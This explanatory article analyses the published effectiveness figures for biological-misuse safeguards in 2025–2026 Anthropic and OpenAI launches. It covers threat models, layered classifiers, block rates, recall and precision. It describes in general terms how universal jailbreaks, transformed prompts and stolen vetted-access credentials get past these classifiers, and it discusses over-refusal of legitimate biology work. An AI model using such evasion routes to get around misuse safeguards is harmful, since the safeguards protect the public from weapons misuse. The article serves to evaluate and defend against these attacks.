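# Reported effectiveness of biological-misuse safeguards in 2025 frontier AI launches

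## The 2025 launches and the idea of a control indicator

Biological-misuse safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes to make it hard for people to use a language model to make or obtain biological weapons. They range from training the model to refuse certain requests to banning the accounts of people who keep making them. Language models can explain biology methods and help work out why an experiment failed, and the same help could in principle serve someone trying to build a weapon. Developers therefore test new models for dangerous knowledge before release, and the larger companies have written policies that tie the results to protective measures.

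In 2025 two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, decided that their policies called for stronger protection. Between May and August they released three systems with new safeguards, because they could not rule out that the systems would help someone trying to make a weapon. They also published figures on how well the safeguards worked. These figures are percentages of blocked prompts, hours of expert effort, counts of successful attacks and quiz scores, which cannot be converted into one another. To judge them, a reader needs to know what the safeguards were meant to stop and what result would be good enough.

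### Three launches

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, every Claude model ran under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds a stricter security standard against theft of the model and a stricter deployment standard, which requires safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. A model triggers ASL-3 if it crosses the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, meaning that it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such a weapon.

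Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4, its first model released under ASL-3, on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision to use ASL-3. Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on stand-in tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for ASL-3. After the Sonnet 3.7 launch, it had decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model regardless, partly to be ready and partly to start finding faults in the new safeguards early. It kept open the option of returning to ASL-2.

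Anthropic presented raising the safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution that its policy allows. In the same announcement, it also stated that the policy requires the higher standard whenever the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Under that wording, the company has to show that a model is safe enough for the lower standard, so the decision looks less optional than the word "precautionary" suggests.

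OpenAI's equivalent level is High capability, which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines, for biology and chemistry, as meaningful help to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help has to go beyond what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. (Anthropic measures added harm against a different baseline, the tools of 2023.) OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before OpenAI releases a High model to the public.

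OpenAI gave notice before its models reached the High level. On 18 June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described the company's layered protections, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that some successors of its reasoning model o3 would probably reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

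The first came a month later, on 17 July, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks for a user. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the launch as High anyway, reasoning that earlier models were already close to the High threshold and that a series of small improvements can cross it without any single test detecting the change. The day after the release, Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive mitigations.

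GPT-5 followed on 7 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) extends the High treatment to gpt-5-thinking, the family's reasoning model, with the same admission about evidence. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that a version of the model without refusal training was broadly similar in capability to the corresponding version of o3. OpenAI had not treated o3 as High, so the change in status reflects greater caution in reading the evidence more than a measured jump in capability.

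GPT-5 was also the first model that OpenAI both treated as High and offered through its API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. This complicates enforcement, because OpenAI may see harmful requests from a developer without knowing which of the developer's customers sent them. OpenAI introduced an optional identifier that lets developers tell their users apart, and reserved the right to cut off developers who decline to use it after repeated harmful requests.

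Nobody showed that the model had crossed its threshold in any of these three cases. The published figures therefore describe how well the safeguards work against a risk of unknown size.

### The person the safeguards are meant to stop

Both companies built their safeguards around much the same imagined attacker, someone with limited expertise who relies on the model as a tutor through a long project. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says such a person would need "substantial and persistent guidance", which Anthropic takes to mean dozens of queries over weeks if not months. OpenAI gives no count of queries. It worked with outside experts to map the steps by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and concluded that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently over weeks or months. OpenAI also guards against a second case,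 in which the model helps a trained expert.

The rationale for the long time span is that a single document does not resolve the difficulties of making a weapon. Anthropic describes the processes as demanding a lot of knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often held up at one or more bottleneck steps. A novice who gets help with one problem tries again and gets stuck on another.

The agreement between the two companies is some evidence that their shared picture is right, though perhaps weaker evidence than it appears. SecureBio advised both of them, so they did not reach that picture independently. Anthropic also withheld the specifics of its threat models to avoid giving anyone ideas, so outsiders cannot check the "dozens" figure. Anthropic acknowledges that the picture could be wrong, because a novice might get a good plan from the model in one short session and then carry it out alone.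 It thinks sustained advice is far more likely to matter, and it "provisionally excluded" short interactions from its main analysis while admitting that it had no confident view of how likely they were.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help it is meant to withhold. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. If this threat model is right, the safeguards have to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are far more dangerous than any one leaked answer.

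Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs 30 answers and that tricking the model into giving each one separately takes three hours of trial and error. The attacker faces 90 hours of work and makes failed attempts that the developer can notice. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker has to find only one method and can then use it for all the remaining questions. The attacker may not even have to find it, because a skilled hobbyist can post a method online for someone with no talent for jailbreaking to copy. Anthropic regards this public route as the most important version of the threat, and notes that when it first wrote the ASL-3 commitment, such jailbreaks were widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use.

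A universal jailbreak also has to keep the model's answers useful. Disguising a request often makes the reply vaguer or less accurate, and a novice would struggle to spot the errors. Anthropic therefore focuses on "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which work across questions and preserve most of the detail and correctness of an unguarded answer. It treats both properties as matters of degree.

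The companies therefore tolerate some leaks. Anthropic states that its ASL-3 deployment measures do not aim to prevent non-universal jailbreaks or withhold commonly available single facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, although they may do so incidentally. A screenshot of one forbidden answer is thus weak evidence that these safeguards have failed at their stated purpose.

### The layers

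Neither company relies on one barrier. The defences run roughly in the order in which an attacker would meet them.

1. Refusal training. The developer trains the model itself to decline. OpenAI trained its models to refuse all requests for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable assistance on dual-use topics, meaning biology that serves both medicine and weapons. At Anthropic this layer belongs to the older Level 2 protections.

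2. Real-time classifiers. These are separate models that read a conversation as it happens and can block it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check both what the user writes and what the model produces. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses, and at launch aimed them only at biological weapons. OpenAI uses two stages: a fast classifier picks out anything to do with biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response.

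3. Offline monitoring. Other classifiers go over conversations afterwards. They can be larger and more accurate because no user is waiting, but they cannot stop the answer they are examining. Their use is in finding jailbreaks that got past the real-time layer and in estimating how often that happens.

4. Account bans. OpenAI combines automated scanning with review by biological-threat experts, bans users who seek weapons help, tries to stop them returning under new accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. Anthropic's ASL-3 documents give bans much less prominence; enforcement of its usage policy sits in the Level 2 baseline.

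5. Bug bounty and repair. Both companies invite selected outsiders to submit universal jailbreaks, and both watch public forums for methods in circulation. Anthropic pays contractors to watch black markets as well. When a jailbreak turns up, the developer patches the system, for instance by generating many variants of the attack and retraining the classifier on them.

6. Vetted access. Legitimate researchers sometimes need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic exempts customers whose legitimacy and security it has checked. OpenAI was still building its programme at the time of both launches, and planned to keep blocking weaponization requests even for approved users.

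Only refusal training and the real-time classifiers can keep a harmful answer from appearing. Monitoring, bans and repair follow an attempt or a success, and they help only if they take effect before the attacker finishes a project lasting weeks or months. Vetted access deliberately exempts some customers, so it is only as safe as the checks on them. A test of the classifiers alone will understate the protection if bans work well, and overstate it if an attacker can get an exempt customer's credentials.

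OpenAI makes two claims about its whole safeguard stack that are hard to reconcile. In describing the design, it states that with the safeguards in place "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". Later, in discussing whether the measures suffice, it accepts that someone may discover an unknown universal jailbreak after launch, but argues that the difficulty of doing so, bans and quick repair make this risk small enough. Evidence can bear only on the second claim. Because that claim is about degree, assessing it depends on how small the risk must be to be acceptable.

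### Risk tolerance, risk indicators and control indicators

Other dangerous industries have a standard way of answering that question. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI. The paper's vocabulary makes it possible to ask what a safeguard figure is for.

The starting point is a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer must not exceed. Ideally it is expressed as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, it can be a cap on the probability of a described event. In aviation, for example, the US regulator requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, and observed in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set one for itself.

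Nobody can measure a model's risk directly, so developers have to express the risk tolerance through measurable proxies. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the danger, such as a score on a test of hazardous capability, and a key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. Their thresholds are paired, so if a model reaches a given KRI threshold, its safeguards must reach the corresponding KCI threshold. In a fictional example from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect it at a specified security level to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. For safeguards against misuse, the paper suggests a score on a jailbreak benchmark or the number of jailbroken interactions per month as possible KCIs.

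The three quantities constrain one another. Write T for the tolerance and D for the yearly risk that a model at the KRI threshold would pose with no safeguards. If safeguards remove a fraction c of that risk, what remains is D × (1 − c), and keeping it at or below T requires

c ≥ 1 − T/D.

Suppose the tolerance is a 0.1% chance per year of some specified attack, and the unguarded model would bring a 2% chance. Safeguards must then remove at least 95% of the risk. For a more capable model with an unguarded risk of 4%, the minimum rises to 97.5%. If the best available safeguards remove only 90%, the same tolerance rules out any model whose unguarded risk exceeds 1%. Campos and colleagues expect developers to be in this last position, with few mitigations to choose from and mainly able to vary the model's capability. They want any developer that cannot meet the required KCI threshold to stop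 development until it can.

The fraction of risk that real safeguards remove varies by attacker, and the main difficulty is estimating D at all. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

The policies behind the 2025 launches share this scheme's if-then structure but lack its numbers. The "if" is a verbal description of what a model could help a novice do, which the companies judge with a set of tests. The "then" is a standard for safeguards, worded as "robust to persistent attempts" at Anthropic and "sufficiently minimize" at OpenAI, where an internal group of company leaders advises on whether the safeguards meet it. Anthropic said it set no numerical target because the chance that AI helps someone deploy such a weapon is not yet empirically established, so it saw no solid statistics from which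 to derive a required level of robustness. It aimed instead for "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. This explanation is reasonable, but without a target Anthropic's published test results have no pass mark, and anyone who wants to use one of the figures as a KCI has to supply the threshold afterwards.

### Recall, precision and false positives

Several of the figures describe classifiers, and most of those are one of three simple ratios. In an example with invented counts, a classifier receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are truly harmful, and sorts them as follows.

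| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful (90 out of 288, or about 31%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags (198 out of 9,900, or 2%). The same ratios apply when the target is a topic instead of a harm, as with OpenAI's first-stage classifier, which screens for any biology content.

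A developer can usually raise recall by making the classifier flag messages more readily, but this also blocks more innocent users. OpenAI chose to favour recall and accepted that its system would sometimes prevent safe uses. Precision also depends heavily on how rare harmful messages are. If only 10 of the 10,000 were harmful, the same classifier would flag 9 of them along with about 200 harmless ones, and precision would fall to roughly 4% with recall and the false-positive rate unchanged. Precision on a test set full of dangerous prompts is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic.

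Recall has a different weakness, which follows from the threat model. If the classifier misses one harmful message in ten at random, a novice who needs 30 answers will have about 27 requests flagged and almost certainly won't get the full set on a first pass. But a universal jailbreak makes the misses systematic. The ten unflagged messages in the table could come from ten different users or from one person whose jailbreak works every time, and recall is 90% in both cases.

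## Anthropic's classifier block rates

Most of Anthropic's figures for its real-time classifiers are block rates. A block rate is the share of test prompts for which the classifiers stop either the prompt or the model's answer, so it is recall on the prompts the tester chose. In May 2025 Anthropic published block rates from 64.6% to 100% for a single set of classifiers, and differences in the test prompts account for the whole range.

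### From written rules to a stopped answer

The method behind these systems comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). It uses a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of content to block and content to allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the blocked list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed list also matters for security, since adding training data generated from it improved robustness by over 40%. This is probably because developers cap how many harmless messages a classifier may flag, so a classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with the dangerous kind must flag less of everything to stay under the cap.

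A language model then turns the rules into training examples. It has to be a helpful-only model, meaning a version without refusal training, because an ordinary model would decline to write many of them. It writes questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The team creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless text from contractors. If the threat changes, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting examples by hand.

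The team uses these data to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier reads what the user wrote. The output classifier's task is harder because chatbots display an answer while still producing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer.

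Write p_t for the estimate after t tokens. An answer of T tokens gets through only if the largest of p_1, …, p_T stays at or below the threshold, so a single spike is enough to cut off a harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. The score they train on is

(1 − ω) × p_t + ω × max(p_1, …, p_t),

where the weight ω climbs from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, every token contributes to the learning, which keeps it stable. By the end, the classifier is practising the task it will actually perform, which is to keep its highest score low on harmless answers and push it high on harmful ones.

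When the output classifier stops an answer midway, the user may already have read harmful text. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues examined 10,000 outputs produced by jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took each answer the output classifier had caught and cut it off at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the truncated text was still harmful. Counting those as failures lowers the block rate to about 95.5%. The paper's main automated results are based on whole outputs and do not include this small correction.

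### What counts as a successful attack

An attack can get past the classifiers and still obtain nothing of use, so Anthropic also grades answers against a rubric to decide whether they are harmful enough to count. To build the rubric, a helpful-only model answers the question five times. A language model lists the specific details in each answer, grouped by topic (typically 8 to 18 topics per answer), and merges the lists into one rubric of recurring details. A language-model grader then counts how many of the rubric's topics a jailbroken answer covers. An average unguarded answer covers about two-thirds of them.

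The pass mark for a jailbroken answer is a fraction of the number of rubric topics the average unguarded answer covers. Sharma and colleagues set it at a quarter in their automated tests, with a minimum of two topics, and at half in their bug bounty. If the average unguarded answer covers eight of a rubric's 12 topics, the pass marks are two and four topics, so a jailbroken answer that covers three counts as a successful attack in the automated tests but not in the bounty.

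A developer can therefore lower its attack success rate without touching its safeguards, just by asking for more detail before it counts an attack as a success. The bounty results give some idea of the size of the effect. Of 113 submitted reports, nine answered more than six of the ten target questions at the half mark. When the researchers required the full detail of an unguarded answer, no report got past five. (The lower mark in the automated tests came with an extra hurdle for the attacker: another model had to confirm that the answer really addressed the original question. The bounty had no such check.)

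The rubric makes mistakes in both directions. Very long answers gain points just by being long, and the grader does not reliably distinguish general background from usable instructions. Malfunctions seem to matter less. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the grader in a public demonstration refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but that a corrected rerun would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% overall.

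### The January 2025 result

The most often quoted figure is that Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues obtained it with the quarter pass mark and classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, guarding the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated synthetic attacks by combining ten questions about chemical weapons with known jailbreak techniques, some of their own, and various text transformations, then discarded any prompt that failed even against a helpful-only model. Anthropic puts the total at about 10,000 prompts, while the paper describes a held-out set of 5,681, built from techniques not used to augment the training data.

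Holding out techniques makes this a better test than one that repeats the training examples. But the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives. This probably inflates the result somewhat.

The 86% is for Claude with refusal training and no classifiers, and it depends heavily on the prompts. Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random sample of prompts from their bounty, this time with the half mark, and attacks succeeded against the refusal-trained model about 14% of the time. Even the helpful-only model gave a passing answer to just 16% of the prompts, probably because many participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer contained the details in the rubric. An input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and both classifiers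 together reduced it to 0.5%.

A system with no safeguards would have scored 84% on the bounty prompts if the score were the share of attacks that failed. The relative reduction in successful attacks is more informative than that share. Adding classifiers to a refusal-trained model reduced successful attacks by about 95% in the synthetic test and about 96% in the replay. These figures are surprisingly close, given that the tests used different prompts, pass marks and classifier versions. The bounty participants had written their prompts to get past the same classifiers that the replay tested, whereas nobody could revise the synthetic attacks after a block.

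The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant at that sample size. The classifiers also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's list prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges. Users' inputs in those exchanges were about 30 times longer than the answers, so most of the cost came from processing inputs.

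None of this measures the protection on Claude Opus 4. The classifiers in the January test were built to detect chemical weapons content. The classifiers Anthropic deployed in May were for biological weapons, used different rules and training data, and ran on a different model.

### The figures published with Opus 4

Anthropic's published results for its biology classifiers come from release candidates, the versions it was testing just before launch. In these results, a block means that the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

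| Test set | What it contains | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Benchmark questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Benchmark questions on virology | 72.3% |
| Internal uplift trial | Material from a trial about planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Transformed questions | About 10,000 variants of 25 harmful questions | 99.7% |
| Past bounty attacks | Jailbreaks that had drawn out at least half of the unguarded detail | 98.3% |

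The first three are coverage tests, which check whether the classifiers recognise the subject when nobody is trying to hide it. Anthropic did not expect to block all of WMDP or VCT, which have the two lowest figures. Both benchmarks deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions, because publishing them would spread hazardous information. The remaining questions mix worrying and ordinary biology, and a classifier that blocked them all would obstruct much legitimate work. Nobody has established what share a classifier should block, so a rise from 64.6% to 80% could mean better protection or just more false alarms.

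The internal trial is closer to the actual threat, and its 100% block rate is the desired result. But Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts, and participants in a planning exercise presumably had little reason to disguise their requests. The figure is good evidence that the classifiers detect plain requests for the information they are meant to withhold, but little evidence that they detect disguised ones.

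To test disguised requests, Anthropic reused attacks from its earlier bounty that had extracted at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. It ran them against both the previous system and the release candidate for the new classifiers. The previous system blocked 93.1% and the release candidate 98.3%, so about a quarter as many attacks got through. No one had found a universal jailbreak for the previous system in thousands of hours of human attacks, so Anthropic reasoned that a new system that did better on the same attacks was probably at least as robust.

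This is a reasonable way to give a percentage some meaning when no target exists. One limitation, which Sharma and colleagues noted about a similar comparison in their own paper, is that the attackers had been working against a different system. Someone who meets a new classifier will look for its particular weaknesses, and a collection of old attacks won't include the methods they find. Anthropic also warned that its deployed classifiers are smaller than those in its large public challenge and tuned to a lower false-positive rate, and might be less robust than the challenge results imply.

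### 10,000 variants of 25 questions

The 99.7% figure comes from the largest test, which used about 10,000 prompts built from 25 questions. A biology expert wrote the questions to resemble those Anthropic expects from an attacker. Anthropic applied a variety of known jailbreak transformations to them and dropped any prompts too convoluted for even a helpful-only model to answer, leaving an average of about 400 per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not Opus 4, generated the answers.

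With 10,000 independent tests, the statistical margin around 99.7% would be about a tenth of a percentage point either way. But the tests are not independent. If the classifiers recognise a question easily, they will probably recognise it in most of its 400 forms, and if they have a gap around some topic, many of the variants will fall into it together. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. With n tests in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the equivalent number of independent tests is

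n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

For n = 10,000 and m = 400, a correlation of just 0.1 reduces the sample to the equivalent of about 245 independent tests and makes the margin of error more than six times as wide as it would be with no correlation. A correlation of 1 reduces it to the equivalent of 25. Anthropic has not published the correlation, but there is reason to think it is well above zero. In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues ran, the safeguards failed on the hardest of the ten questions in four reports and on the easiest in more than 30. With that much variation, the choice of the 25 questions could easily matter more than the number of variants.

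A classifier can also have high recall and still miss a universal jailbreak, because the variants share transformations as well as questions. Suppose Anthropic had applied exactly 400 transformations to each of the 25 questions, and one worked on every question while the other 399 never worked. The classifiers would miss 25 of 10,000 prompts and score 99.75%, even though the one successful transformation was a universal jailbreak. The published figure allows for about 30 misses. Anthropic would surely have noticed such a pattern, but readers can't rule it out from the percentage alone. It would be much more useful to know how many questions the most successful transformation unlocked. Sharma and colleagues reported something close to this for their chemical-weapons test, in which no single transformation succeeded on all ten questions.

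The transformations were also already known. A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that the most effective jailbreak got 92% to 100% of its queries past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier, depending on the Claude model, also on a set of 25 harmful prompts. The classifiers had changed in the meantime, so this result does not contradict the 99.7%, but it does show that a high block rate on familiar attacks guarantees little against an unfamiliar one.

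### What robustness costs in refusals

Block rates should be read alongside overall refusal rates, because a classifier that blocks everything has a perfect block rate. Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and Sharma and colleagues called its refusal rates impractically high. The widely quoted claim that human attackers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak refers to this prototype. Later versions refused far less traffic.

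| System | Subject of the rules | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | CBRN weapons | About 44% |
| Improved version of the prototype | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% |
| January 2025 test system | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |
| 2026 system | CBRN weapons | 0.05% |

The fall from 44% to 1.74% came after Anthropic wrote a much longer list of permitted content, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training examples more widely. The improved version also did better than the prototype on replayed attacks, which simply loosening the thresholds would not have achieved. A better classifier can reduce both false positives and missed attacks, but any given classifier still trades one off against the other, so a block rate is incomplete without the refusal rate at the same setting. Anthropic did not publish a refusal rate on ordinary traffic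 alongside the 99.7% and 98.3% block rates.

An average refusal rate over all traffic also hides the effect on biologists, because most chatbot users don't ask about advanced biology. If one conversation in 500 concerned advanced biology and a classifier refused a fifth of those, the overall refusal rate would be only 0.04%, but biologists would find the product close to unusable.

Specialised tests suggest that the classifiers wrongly block advanced science questions more often than basic ones. Sharma and colleagues ran the January 2025 classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from two standard benchmarks. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26% on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. On ordinary users' chemistry questions, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused.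 For biology, Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of 17.9% on GPQA questions, which rose to 21.5% after an exercise in retraining the classifier against new attacks. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors in the chemistry tests, so part of the problem is that a small model cannot follow difficult science well enough to tell whether it is dangerous.

### The 2026 redesign

Anthropic designed its next generation of classifiers to fix a weakness and reduce running costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old output classifier read the answer without the question, so it could miss harmful answers that look innocent on their own. The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with its prompt. Human testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt, but the change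 made the classifiers 50% more expensive to run.

Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages to reduce compute. The first stage, which uses little compute, screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it never refuses a request itself.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As a language model writes each token, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score, which it smooths over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues, using two of Google's open models as an example, estimate that it takes about 377,000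 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system decides on a weighted sum of both scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Combining the probe with a text classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe reads the guarded model's internal state, while the classifier reads the text. Their scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less than those of two text classifiers. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

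Cunningham and colleagues tested the complete system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a "shadow deployment" that classified conversations without acting on the verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges. The system used 3.5% of the compute that the previous generation needed. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the guarded model, using Claude Opus 4 as its example, compared with 23.7% for the January 2025 system.

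Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's refusal rate, comparing it with the 0.38 percentage points reported in January 2025. But the earlier figure is the difference in refusals between a guarded and an unguarded model, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, with chemical-weapons rules, while the 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that a system with CBRN rules would have blocked. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the previous generation for their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, which would make the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs in the same paper refused even less than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%. Refusals were already low before the 2026 system, which mainly improved robustness and reduced compute.

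The paper puts much less weight on block rates than its predecessor did. It still uses a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming to choose between designs, and the best probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks in that set. But its main measure of robustness is how often human attackers discover a serious weakness, and it warns that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of test cases. That caution applies equally to the 99.7% figure from May 2025.

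### Fable 5 and the safety margin

In 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, a sharp shift in the trade-off towards blocking for a much more capable model. Anthropic had concluded from its own assessments that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. The system also now passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, so the user still gets a reply.

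Anthropic calls the setting a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway to be surer of catching the harmful ones. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, then narrowed it in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier cut biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model was still unsuitable for professional biology research.

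The 85% figure measures how much less the new classifier obstructs legitimate users. For harmful and dual-use research content, Anthropic said only that it had verified that the classifier would "generally trigger." It gave no block rate for this content before or after the change, so readers cannot tell whether the classifier became easier to evade.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* is based on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the 133 million chats between May 2025, when the company first deployed models with the safeguards, and April 2026, so the block rate for that traffic was zero.

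## Recall and precision of OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's biology monitor covered all of ChatGPT agent's traffic from launch. OpenAI published separate recall and precision figures for the monitor's two stages instead of a block rate, and also scored the refusal training, the layer before the monitor. It did not report how often a harmful request gets past all three layers. Estimating that rate by multiplying the layers' failure rates requires assumptions that are probably wrong.

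### The path of a message

The system relies on a taxonomy that OpenAI derived from its threat model. Its main classes are:

- Biological weaponization: help that belongs to real weapons processes and is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual use: help that meaningfully improves someone's ability to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
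- Low-risk dual use: general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

For ordinary users, the line between blocked and allowed content runs between high-risk and low-risk dual use.

Refusal training is the first safeguard, and a two-stage monitor checks the text separately. A fast topical classifier sends anything it identifies as biology to a reasoning monitor, a language model that reasons through the content before deciding which class of the taxonomy, if any, it falls into. That decision determines whether the user may see the response. In each turn of a conversation, the monitor checks the user's message, the agent's calls to external tools and the final answer.

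Splitting the monitor into two stages saves compute, as it does in Anthropic's 2026 design, but biology text that the topical classifier misses never reaches the reasoning monitor.

ChatGPT agent also shows users a running summary of its reasoning and actions. OpenAI acknowledged that forbidden information could briefly appear in this summary before the system blocks the final answer, though it thought the information was unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. The blocked answer would still count as caught in a recall figure, even if the user had already seen some of the information in the summary.

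### Refusal-training scores

OpenAI scored refusal training without the monitor. The score is the share of prompts that received a safe response, either a refusal or a suitably general answer. One test set came from red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs who had tried to extract forbidden content from ChatGPT agent. The other was a heavily filtered set of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic. OpenAI used both sets again for GPT-5.

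| Model | Red-teamers' prompts | Production-like prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.779 | 0.905 |
| o3 | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| ChatGPT agent | 0.879 | 0.969 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.936 | 0.968 |

On its own, ChatGPT agent gave an unsafe response to 12.1% of the red-teamers' prompts and 3.1% of the production-like ones. OpenAI says its other safeguards have to handle these cases.

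The rise from 0.879 to 0.921 probably overstates GPT-5's improvement a little, because the red-teamers wrote the prompts used to test it while working against ChatGPT agent. Surprisingly, the smaller GPT-5 model scored higher than the larger one on both sets. This may be because a weaker model has less knowledge, so its answers contain less dangerous detail when its training fails.

Neither set shows how often the models refuse harmless questions.

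### How OpenAI tested the monitor

OpenAI reported these figures for the monitor in July 2025.

| Stage | What it has to pick out | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology, among all conversations | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk dual use, among biology conversations | 0.838 | 0.647 |

(OpenAI also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages. It presumably means that the software almost always runs, and it should not be read as accuracy.)

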